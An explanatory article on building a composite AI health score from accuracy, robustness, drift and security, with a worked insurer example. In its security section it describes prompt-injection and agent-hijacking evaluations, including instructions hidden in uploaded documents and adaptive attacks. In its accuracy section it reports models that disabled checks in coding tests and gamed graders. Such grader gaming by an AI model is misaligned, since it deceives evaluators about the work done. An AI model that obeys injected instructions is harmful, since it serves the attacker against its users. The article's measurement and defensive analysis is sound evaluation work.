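# Combining accuracy, robustness, drift and security into one AI health score

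## What an AI health score combines and why organisations want one

An AI health score is a single number or grade that summarises the state of an AI system in use. Organisations that run such systems measure several things about them, each in its own unit. The score combines these measurements so that a manager can read the result at a glance, usually with a colour beside it. Statisticians call this kind of measure a composite index. A familiar example is the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

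A full score has four components. Accuracy is how often the system's answers are right. Robustness is how much of that accuracy remains when the inputs change in ways that should not matter, such as a blurred scan or a reworded question. Drift is how far the data reaching the system have moved away from the data of a reference period. A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Security is how well the system withstands deliberate attacks. Testers often measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a fixed set of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. Robustness and security overlap because many attackers also alter inputs, but an attacker searches for the alterations that do the most damage rather than leaving them to chance.

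The raw measured value of a component is its reading. Readings in different units cannot go straight into a sum, so the builder of the score first converts each one to a component score between 0 (worst) and 100 (best). Each component score then gets a weight, and the health score $H$ is usually the weighted average

$$H = w_A A + w_R R + w_D D + w_S S, \qquad w_A + w_R + w_D + w_S = 1,$$

where $A$, $R$, $D$ and $S$ are the component scores for accuracy, robustness, drift and security.

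A weighted average is a compensatory rule, meaning that a good result on one component can make up for a bad one on another. Sometimes the builder wants this. A system that loses a point of accuracy and gains two of robustness may well be about as good as before. But averaging can also cause masking, where one component fails badly and the other three keep the health score within its acceptable range. Masking may lead to false reassurance, where people who read the score act as if the system were sound when it is not. Either can occur without the other. A team that also reads the four component scores every week may notice a failure despite the masking, and a failure in something the score never covered can cause false reassurance without any masking.

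### One status for each system

Organisations want a single score mostly because they have so many figures to review. An insurer with sixty AI systems and four readings on each has 240 figures to review every month, and many of the managers responsible for those systems did not build them.

Software companies sell tools for this situation. DataRobot's *Deployment dashboard*, a manual page for one of them, describes an at-a-glance view of all a customer's deployed models, with separate summaries for service health, data drift and accuracy. Dataiku's *Ensuring Smooth MLOps With Unified Monitoring* (MLOps means running machine-learning models in production) describes a "triage dashboard" that moves deployments with errors and warnings towards the top of the list so that operators can find them quickly. Both pages come from the vendors themselves, so they are good evidence that companies sell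 such overviews but weak evidence that the overviews work.

A health status used for triage can be crude, because it only settles which system an engineer opens first, and the engineer then looks at the details. A status used as a verdict has to be much more reliable, because nobody looks further at a system marked green. An organisation can move from the first use to the second without anyone deciding to.

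### What NIST found about monitoring

There is little agreed method for building an AI health score. The main recent evidence for this comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described real monitoring or advanced the measurement of AI systems in use. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme.

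The result is six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
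- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Accuracy, robustness and drift fit best under functionality, and security has its own category. A health score with these four components therefore doesn't cover most of the categories on the list. A system could score 100 on every component and still be offline half the day or break the law.

Rao and colleagues list a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools among the problems common to all six categories. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another complained that teams compute their metrics differently for each use, which stops a company from building shared monitoring tools. Health scores have the same problem. If the claims and customer-service departments each choose their own metrics, an 85 for one system may not mean the same thing as an 85 for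 the other, and ranking the two by score could mislead a manager.

The report records what practitioners said and wrote. It does not measure how often monitoring fails or what the failures cost, its quotations come from notes, and it mainly covers generative AI. Still, the accounts of some 200 specialists who looked for accepted guidelines are reasonable evidence on whether such guidelines exist.

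### What the EU AI Act requires

Law might have filled the gap by prescribing a measure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the subject, because it sets duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for providers of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The details differ by property:

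- Accuracy: the provider must declare the levels and the metrics in the instructions for use.
- Robustness: the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which the article suggests backup or fail-safe plans.
- Cybersecurity: the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

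Drift does not appear by name, although a provider could hardly show consistent performance over a lifecycle without watching for it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data after sale, throughout a system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements for such systems, including those in Article 15. They must base this monitoring on a written plan. According to the Commission's *Recital 155* page, the purpose is for providers to learn from experience with the system and take corrective action in good time.

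Neither article requires an overall score. Article 15 treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties and has no provision that lets a provider offset weak cybersecurity with high accuracy. A company may still compute a health score for its own use, but a weighted average above a threshold is not evidence that the system meets each duty.

The article also sets no figures, and researchers have criticised it as vague. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, argue that practitioners face vague robustness requirements and have no concrete protocol for meeting them. They propose a reporting card for models that work on industrial sensor data. It combines drift monitoring,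 estimates of the model's uncertainty and stress tests, and shows the results side by side, ideally with an acceptance threshold for each performance indicator. They allow an aggregated score within robustness but propose none for the whole card, and they largely leave out security.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the European Union signed into law on 8 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 15. That part had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the use cases of Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I. Article 72 is outside the postponed part and still applies from 2 August 2026. Its monitoring duty has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.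 The Commission must issue guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement.

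### What "health" measures in existing products

Vendors have their own definitions of model health, and these have little in common. IBM's *Evaluating AI models*, part of the documentation for its watsonx.governance software, defines model health as how efficiently a deployment processes transactions. Quality, fairness and drift are separate evaluations, so a model that answers every request promptly can count as healthy even if every answer is wrong. IBM's *Model health monitor evaluations* adds that the software calculates the health metrics from records of scoring requests, and that users can set a threshold for each metric.

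Elsewhere the term means nearly the opposite. OneStream's *Combatting Feature and Concept Drift in SensibleAI Forecast*, a guide to forecasting software, describes Model Health Scores that track accuracy in production. Google's *Model health score* concerns the statistical soundness of models built with Meridian, its tool for estimating the effects of advertising. A score of 90 or more suggests no serious statistical issues, and 70 or less suggests possible systematic errors, but Google warns that 95 is not necessarily better than 90. Arthur's AI monitoring platform has separate green, yellow or red health scores for accuracy, drift and how regularly data arrive, but none for robustness or security.

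The most exact formula is in a patent application, *Systems, Methods, and Non-Transitory Computer Readable Medium* (2025), published on 17 July 2025 as US 20250231857. Its "model health score" is roughly the share of a model's expected variable contributions that comes from variables that have not drifted. The software takes the percentage each input variable is expected to contribute to the model's predictions and divides it by the average contribution to get an index. For example, a variable contributing 30% where the average is 10% has an index of 3.0. The software drops variables below a chosen index, such as 1.0, and computes a drift score for each of the rest, with PSI as one option. If a variable's drift score is above a threshold, its index is set to zero. The health score is the sum of the remaining indexes divided by the total.

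Suppose a model has ten variables and four pass the threshold, with indexes of 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5, for a total of 8.0. If the variable with index 2.0 drifts, 6.0 remains and the health score is 75%. The application suggests a first alert below 85% and a second below 70%, so this score would trigger the first. However, the application defines the total inconsistently. Its description adds up only the variables that pass the threshold, while its claims add up all of them, which here makes 10.0. By the claims' definition, the same model scores 60% and triggers the second alert. Under both definitions the score measures only drift and does not count correct answers or successful attacks, although an "aggregate" variant can also include actual performance once outcomes are known.

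Dataiku's software does produce an overall status from unlike measurements, and its documentation gives the rule. According to Dataiku's *API Endpoints*, the "Global status" of an endpoint, the address at which other programs send requests to a model, is the worst of three statuses:

- Deployment status, which, as Dataiku's *Concept* page on monitoring explains, covers whether the deployment itself is healthy.
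- Model status, which Dataiku's *Understanding Model Status* defines as the worst result among the latest checks on the model.
- Governance status, which depends on whether the model version has the company's approval.

The global status is a grade, and Dataiku's *Prometheus Integration* lists its possible values as healthy, warning, error and no status. Good results do not offset bad ones, so a healthy deployment cannot make up for a model that is in error. What the status covers depends on the customer, so a test attack would affect it only if someone had set up that attack as one of the checks.

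### An insurer's score in January and April

An invented example shows how masking happens. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides which claims to pay automatically. In January, 94% of its decisions are right, its robustness (accuracy on altered documents as a share of accuracy on clean ones) is 90%, PSI is 0.05, and 10% of test attacks succeed. By April, accuracy has risen to 96%, robustness has risen to 95%, and PSI has fallen to 0.025, but 70% of test attacks now succeed.

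The insurer uses the accuracy and robustness percentages directly as component scores. For the other two it calculates

$$D = \max\left(0,\; 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PSI}}{0.25}\right)\right), \qquad S = 100 - \text{attack success rate in percent}.$$

| Component | Weight | January reading | January score | April reading | April score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 94% | 94 | 96% | 96 |
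| Robustness | 0.2 | 90% of clean accuracy | 90 | 95% of clean accuracy | 95 |
| Drift | 0.2 | PSI 0.05 | 80 | PSI 0.025 | 90 |
| Security | 0.2 | 10% of attacks succeed | 90 | 70% of attacks succeed | 30 |

The health score for January is

$$0.4 \times 94 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 90 = 89.6,$$

and for April it is

$$0.4 \times 96 + 0.2 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 81.4.$$

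Green starts at 80, so the system is green in both months.

Security fell by 60 points between the two dates. At a weight of 0.2, that drop alone would have lowered the health score by 12 points to 77.6, taking it out of green. Modest improvements in the other components added back 3.8 points (0.8 from accuracy, 1.0 from robustness and 2.0 from drift), but none of them makes the system harder to attack. With April's other readings unchanged, the attack success rate could rise to 77% before the score dropped below 80, whereas a rule based on the lowest component score would have flagged the system immediately.

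## Measuring accuracy, robustness, drift and security

Each of the four readings in the insurer's table comes from a different procedure, and some take far longer than others. An engineer can compute PSI overnight, but may have to wait half a year to learn whether a payment went to a fraudster.

### Accuracy: audits and delayed outcomes

An organisation can find out whether decisions were right by auditing them or by waiting for their outcomes.

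In an audit, staff draw a random sample of recent decisions, and experienced reviewers decide each case without seeing the system's answer. If the reviewers agree with 470 of 500 decisions, accuracy is 94%. The result can be ready within days, and the organisation can repeat the audit every month. However, the audit measures agreement with the reviewers, who may make the same mistakes as the system. The sample also has to be random, because if the insurer audited only disputed claims, it would miss most of the claims it wrongly paid, since customers rarely dispute decisions in their favour.

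Outcomes are better evidence but come late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes and investigations have to finish first, and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), gives months to years for insurance claims. Sometimes the delay is part of what the system predicts. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next 12 months. The lender has to wait 12 months before it can compare the defaults with the expected five.

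An outcome-based reading taken too early is usually too high. Suppose the insurer paid 2,000 claims in March, of which 100 were fraudulent, and investigators had uncovered 40 of the frauds by the end of April. The payments would then appear 98% correct, when the true figure is 95%. The reading for March will keep falling for months as investigators uncover more frauds, and any fraud they never find will remain counted as a correct decision.

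Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence until the true outcomes are known. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right, so its average confidence over a month estimates that month's accuracy. As Solozobov points out, concept drift breaks the calibration, and the estimate then tends to be too high. An organisation that enters this figure in the accuracy column should label it as an estimate.

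Accuracy is also an average over everyone the system serves. Suppose one claim in ten includes handwritten documents, and in January the insurer's system was right on 94% of claims with or without them. In April it is right on 98% of the other claims but only 78% of those with handwriting. The overall reading is

$$0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times 78 = 96\%,$$

two points better than in January, while errors on claims with handwriting have nearly quadrupled, from 6% to 22%. A separate audit sample for each important group would reveal this. Uneven outcomes cause a similar problem. If 95% of claims deserve payment, a system that simply pays every claim is 95% accurate, which beats the insurer's system in January.

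A language model's output is often free text, which the reviewer has to grade, usually against a reference answer or a list of required points. Agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, can be easier to grade because a program can check the result, for instance whether a refund appears in the database. But an agent can pass such a check without doing the task properly. CAISI, the NIST centre that produced the monitoring report, found models in its own evaluations looking up answers online and disabling checks in coding tests. It separates "solution contamination", where a model gets information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. CAISI advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, with help from AI tools when there are too many to read.

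### Robustness: altered inputs and checks on live traffic

To measure robustness, testers take cases with known answers, make altered copies for which the right answer stays the same, and run the system on both sets. The insurer's testers might blur or tilt scanned documents. If accuracy is 94% on clean documents and 84.6% on altered ones, robustness is 84.6 ÷ 94, or 90%, the January reading. Because the testers already have the answers, the reading is ready as soon as the run ends, and they can repeat the test for every new version of the system. They have to limit the alterations, though. If nobody can read the total on a blurred invoice, the system should send the claim to a human, but the test would penalise it for doing so.

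The ratio can rise because clean accuracy fell. Suppose accuracy on altered documents stays at 84.6% while accuracy on clean ones drops from 94% to 89%. Robustness then rises from 90% to 95%, although the system handles no document better than before. If the audited accuracy also drops by five points, the health score loses 2.0 points for accuracy and gains 1.0 for robustness, so the gain cancels half the loss. The system that pays every claim has a robustness of 100%, because its decisions don't depend on the documents. Testers can avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed baseline, such as clean accuracy at launch, or by reporting accuracy on altered inputs alongside the ratio.

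The robustness result also depends on which alterations the testers choose. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence from one kind of change does not establish robustness to other kinds, and can become outdated when the model, its data or its surroundings change. They want a robustness claim to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. The industrial robustness card of Windmann and colleagues offers a suitable procedure, in which testers compare each stress scenario separately with the clean baseline, raise the severity step by step to see how performance degrades, and identify the weakest scenario. For the insurer, an average of 90% could combine 98% on tilted documents with 82% on blurred ones.

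Staged tests only cover alterations that somebody thought of. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, propose checking live traffic as well. Their monitor stores past inputs and outputs. For each new input $x$ it searches for an earlier input $x'$ that is close to $x$ but received a very different output, meaning that

$$d_X(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d_Z(f(x), f(x')) > \delta,$$

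where $f$ is the system, $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure distance between inputs and between outputs, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are limits set in advance. When the monitor finds such a pair, it raises an alarm and lists the conflicting cases for a person to examine. For text and images, closeness in meaning matters more than closeness in wording or pixels, so a separate model first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. In the team's experiments the monitors took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even on models with more than 350 million parameters, and found considerable numbers of violations in models trained to be robust.

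The live check doesn't require known correct answers and gives results almost immediately, but it measures only consistency, so it raises no alarm if the system wrongly refuses two similar claims. Gupta and colleagues prove that a run without alarms does not show that the system is robust in general, because the inputs that would expose a weakness may not have arrived yet. Some alarms will also be false, since two nearly identical claims on either side of a policy limit should get different answers.

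For a language model, testers can reword questions, add typing errors or reorder the supplied documents. An agent also depends on outside tools and websites, so its tests should include a tool that returns an error, a web page whose layout has changed, and repeated runs of the same task.

### Drift: the population stability index

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so teams use drift as a stand-in for performance. They can measure drift without true outcomes or test cases. The monitoring software divides a variable into categories and compares each category's current share of cases, $p_j$, with its share in the reference period, $q_j$.

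PSI is built from the logarithm of the ratio $p_j/q_j$, which is positive if a category has grown, negative if it has shrunk and 0 if it has not changed. Averaging these logarithms with the current shares gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

This measure generally changes if the two periods swap places. Adding the divergence in the other direction removes the asymmetry:

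$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j} + \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The last step uses $\ln(q_j/p_j) = -\ln(p_j/q_j)$. In every category the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so no term is negative and growth in one category cannot cancel shrinkage in another.

The insurer computes PSI on the type of claim. Its January reading works out as follows.

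| Claim type | Reference share | January share | Difference | Logarithm of ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 40% | 31% | −0.09 | −0.255 | 0.0229 |
| Home | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.0073 |
| Pet | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.0203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.0505 |

Pet claims contribute almost as much to the PSI as motor claims, although the pet share moved by five points and the motor share by nine. This is because the PSI also takes account of relative change, and the pet share grew by half.

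A PSI of 0.05 is a small change by some thresholds but suggests moderate drift by others. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) quotes the usual industry bands, in which a PSI below 0.10 is a small change and one of 0.25 or more is significant. In medical AI, *Metric Hub* (2026) sets an upper limit of 0.2. For credit models, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives bands in which 0.02 to 0.10 already suggests moderate drift. Ba notes that the industry cut-offs have no basis in statistical theory, since the chance of a false alarm at a given PSI depends on the number of categories and the sample size.

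PSI also depends on the choice of categories. If the insurer counted motor and home claims as one type, the same January claims would give a PSI of 0.040, and with a single category PSI is always 0. If a category is empty in one of the periods, PSI is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero. Some software sets that term to zero, so a completely new type of claim adds nothing to PSI. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that remains defined when a category is empty.

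PSI can be computed daily or hourly if enough cases arrive. For a chatbot, the categories can be a fixed list of user intents, such as cancelling a policy. For images and video, monitoring teams typically compute drift on embeddings, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) observe in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* Drift measures reflect only the variables they track. If the insurer tracks only claim types, a switch from typed to handwritten documents leaves its PSI unchanged.

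### Harmless drift and undetected concept drift

A high PSI may be harmless. The insurer, for example, gets more travel claims every summer, but this has no effect on its decisions because it handles them as well as any other type. In other cases, drift makes a model wrong about some people even though their underlying risk hasn't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. When a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, it adds an enquiry to everyone's record. The model then classes some people as high-risk although nobody has become a worse borrower.

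The more serious problem is that PSI can stay at 0 while the system's answers become wrong. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its right answer and $f(x)$ the system's output. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each right answer for a given input. Many monitors use only inputs and outputs, so the figure they produce has the form

$$T\big(x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_n, f(x_n)\big).$$

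This expression does not include the correct answers. As long as nobody changes the system, each input determines its output, so $T$ depends only on the inputs. If the distribution of inputs also stays the same, $T$ has the same distribution before and after the concept drift, so an alarm is no more likely after the drift than before. This also holds when outputs vary randomly, as in most language models, because the variation follows the same pattern in both periods.

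*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank shares, no combination of error scores computed from the inputs can detect a change in the concept alone better than chance. The proof covers PSI on inputs, PSI on outputs and average confidence. When Solozobov changed only the outcomes in a set of loan records, none of the four monitors in the test changed at all.

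Suppose the insurer stops covering phones that travellers leave unattended. The same kinds of claims keep arriving and the system keeps paying them, so PSI doesn't change, but some of the payments are now mistakes. The insurer's chatbot would have the same problem if it kept quoting the old terms to customers who ask the same questions as before. Fraudsters can cause concept drift deliberately by making false claims look statistically like honest ones.

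Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, which monitors can detect. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore counts this mixed kind as detectable. But the monitor reacts only to the change in the inputs, so the size of PSI doesn't show how many answers have become wrong. Solozobov also lists disagreement between models as a possible signal of concept drift. By the argument above, it can help only if at least one of the models keeps learning from new outcomes, because disagreement between two unchanging models also depends only on the inputs. The reliable remedy is to obtain correct answers, and even a small monthly audit supplies some.

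### Security: attack success on a fixed suite

To measure security, testers run a set of attacks against the system, each with a goal such as getting a false claim paid. A judge (a person, a program or another AI model) decides whether each attack achieved its goal. The attack success rate is available as soon as the judging ends, and the team can repeat the test with each release.

An audited accuracy of 94% comes from a random sample of real decisions, so the insurer can expect about 6 mistakes in the next 100 decisions if conditions stay the same. The security reading is also a percentage, but it can't be used to predict failures in this way because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks. Testers decide which attacks to include and how many of each, while real attackers will repeat whatever works. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that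 a measured failure rate depends jointly on the model, the test procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do). Changing any of the other four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The insurer's January rate of 10% might break down like this:

| Attack type | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
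| Instructions hidden in an uploaded document | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Digitally altered photograph | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Invoice from an invented company | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Same loss claimed twice | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Large claim split into small ones | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All types | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A fraudster who knows about hidden instructions succeeds half the time. If the testers added 100 more attempts of the types that never work, the average success rate would fall to 5% without making the system any safer. For an attacker who can choose freely, the relevant figure is the highest success rate of any type, although 20 attempts per type give only a rough estimate. With that rate, the insurer's formula would give a security score of 50 instead of 90.

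Tests of real agents show similar gaps. *INFUSE* (2026) tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate was 51.6% on the most vulnerable of its 40 tasks. Successful attacks also differ in their consequences. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57% across five attack goals, which range from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The script attack had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks, so it matters far more to a risk assessment than the email.

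Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K,$$

which for hidden instructions ($p = 0.5$) reaches 97% after five attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show that one-attempt and many-attempt rates are not comparable. An attack that works 1 time in 100 has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The formula applies to each attack separately and not to an average. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average rose from 57% to 80%, whereas putting 57% into the formula would predict nearly 100%. The likely reason is that some of the attacks rarely worked however often the testers repeated them.

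A fixed suite also goes out of date. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who test a system by attacking it) then developed attacks for that model that reached 81%. The model is old, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that tailored attacks succeed more often. It tested several defences on a small Qwen model. Averaged across the defences, the highest success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with attacks that adapted to the defence. Part of that gap may come from how the cases were chosen, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases already found to be vulnerable. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that security benchmarks decay as fast as people disclose and patch vulnerabilities.

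Open competitions are one way to find new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded against every model at least once. According to the research paper on the competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 8,648 of about 271,000 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Under the insurer's formula, even the most vulnerable of these models would get a security score of 91.5.

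The judge affects the reading too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) studied attempts to get forbidden answers out of language models. Simply repeating the same requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, and 50% of the time when another model evaluated the answers. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reading is

$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1 - \alpha),$$

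where $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $u$ is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the readings come out at 60% and 46%. An update that only changes a chatbot's style could shift the insurer's reading in the same way.

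A test suite that finds no failures gives strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur calculates this for 520 independent trials. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the system fails 1 time in 200 as if it fails 1 time in 100. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, so it hardly helps to decide between those two rates.

A fixed suite is much better at showing deterioration. The success rate of attacks on the insurer's system rose from 10% in January to 70% in April, with the same attacks and the same judge, so the system had almost certainly become easier to attack. It therefore makes sense to keep one part of the suite fixed for comparison over time, have red-teamers write new attacks against the current system for another part, and report the two success rates separately.

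### The four readings as evidence

| Component | Unit | How often | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | % of checked decisions | Monthly audits; outcomes as they arrive | Days for audits; months or years for outcomes | Small groups hidden in the average |
| Robustness | % of clean accuracy | Each release | None after the test | Alterations nobody tested |
| Drift | PSI, from 0 upwards | Daily or hourly | Almost none | Concept drift with unchanged inputs |
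| Security | % of test attacks | Each release | None after judging | New attacks |

Only accuracy measures an outcome. If a sound audit shows that accuracy has fallen, people have already received wrong decisions. Drift is a warning sign, so a PSI of 0.3 is a reason to audit the affected claims but does not prove that anything has gone wrong with them. Robustness and security readings come from staged tests, so they describe what the system does under conditions that may not occur in use.

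The insurer's system could therefore be 96% accurate in April even though 70% of test attacks succeeded, because few of the audited claims came from anyone trying to attack it. Accuracy may stay near 96% until fraudsters find out that the attacks work, and the losses would appear in outcomes only months after that.

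## Putting the four readings on one scale

The health score can rise or fall depending on how a builder converts the readings into component scores. To convert them, builders mostly use fixed end points, comparison with the past, distance from a target, or a pass mark.

### Fixed end points

The builder picks a reading $x_0$ that scores 0 and a reading $x_{100}$ that scores 100, and places every other reading $x$ in proportion:

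$$\text{component score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_0}{x_{100} - x_0}.$$

The insurer did this for all four components. Accuracy and robustness run from 0% to 100%, the attack success rate from 100% down to 0%, and PSI from 0.25 down to 0.

Someone on the team might object that most of the accuracy scale is wasted, since a system that simply pays every claim would already score 95. Suppose the team therefore scores accuracy from 92% (0) to 98% (100) and changes nothing else. The accuracy score becomes 33.3 in January and 66.7 in April, so the health score for January is

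$$0.4 \times 33.3 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 90 = 65.3,$$

and for April it is

$$0.4 \times 66.7 + 0.2 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 69.7.$$

On the new scale, the system appears healthier in April, although successful attacks rose from 10% to 70%. One percentage point of accuracy used to add 0.4 points to the health score. It now adds 6.7, because the whole scale covers only six percentage points of accuracy. The fall in security still lowers the score by 12 points, but a gain of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy now offsets it, compared with 30 before. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 on both scales, so someone who reads only the weights would not notice the change.

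Less extreme choices of scale can also reverse the direction of the change. Between January and April, the health score falls by one point if the accuracy scale runs from 90% to 100%, but rises by one point if it runs from 90% to 98%.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a contest for AI agents that do industrial maintenance tasks. The organisers scored each of two tracks by combining three measures, one of which, similarity in meaning, had a weight of 10%. The other two ran from 0 to 100, but this one ran from 0 to 1, so it never added more than 0.05 points per track. The winner finished 0.227 points ahead. With all three measures on the same scale, the runner-up would have won by 0.126 points, and third and fourth place would also have gone to different teams.

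Builders who don't want to choose end points often use the lowest and highest values in their data. With data from only January and April, the insurer's scores for accuracy, robustness and drift would go from 0 to 100, while its security score would go from 100 to 0. The health score would rise from 20 to 80. More months of data would reduce this swing, but each new extreme moves an end point and changes the scores of earlier months. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that the builder then has to recalculate the old values to keep them comparable.

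The conversion matters less in some indices. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) recalculated a ranking of 135 countries with seven conversion methods. The choice of method had little effect on the ranks as long as they combined the results with arithmetic averages. But that index has 38 indicators, so the scale of any one has little effect on the total, while a health score has only four components, one of which may carry 40% of the weight.

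### Comparison with the past

A team can also standardise a reading by subtracting its past average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the reading usually varies. The result is a z-score. In one check, Adeleke and colleagues set the average at 50 and make each standard deviation worth 10 points, which keeps most scores between 0 and 100.

Suppose the insurer's accuracy has averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while its attack success rate has averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points, because it swings from release to release. April's accuracy of 96% is two standard deviations better than average and scores 70. An attack success rate of 70% is 2.5 standard deviations worse and scores 25. Even with robustness and drift at 50, the health score is

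$$0.4 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 25 = 53,$$

which is slightly better than usual. Standardising magnifies small movements in a stable component and shrinks large ones in an erratic component, so the insurer's poor record on security makes the April failure look less unusual.

The baseline can move as well. If 70% of attacks keep succeeding for long enough, 70% becomes the average, and the security score climbs back to 50 even though nobody has fixed anything. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that standardised scores stop being comparable over time if the mean and spread change, whereas scores on a fixed scale stay comparable. They add that standardising may not work well on very skewed data. PSI readings are often skewed, since they can't go below 0 and have no upper limit.

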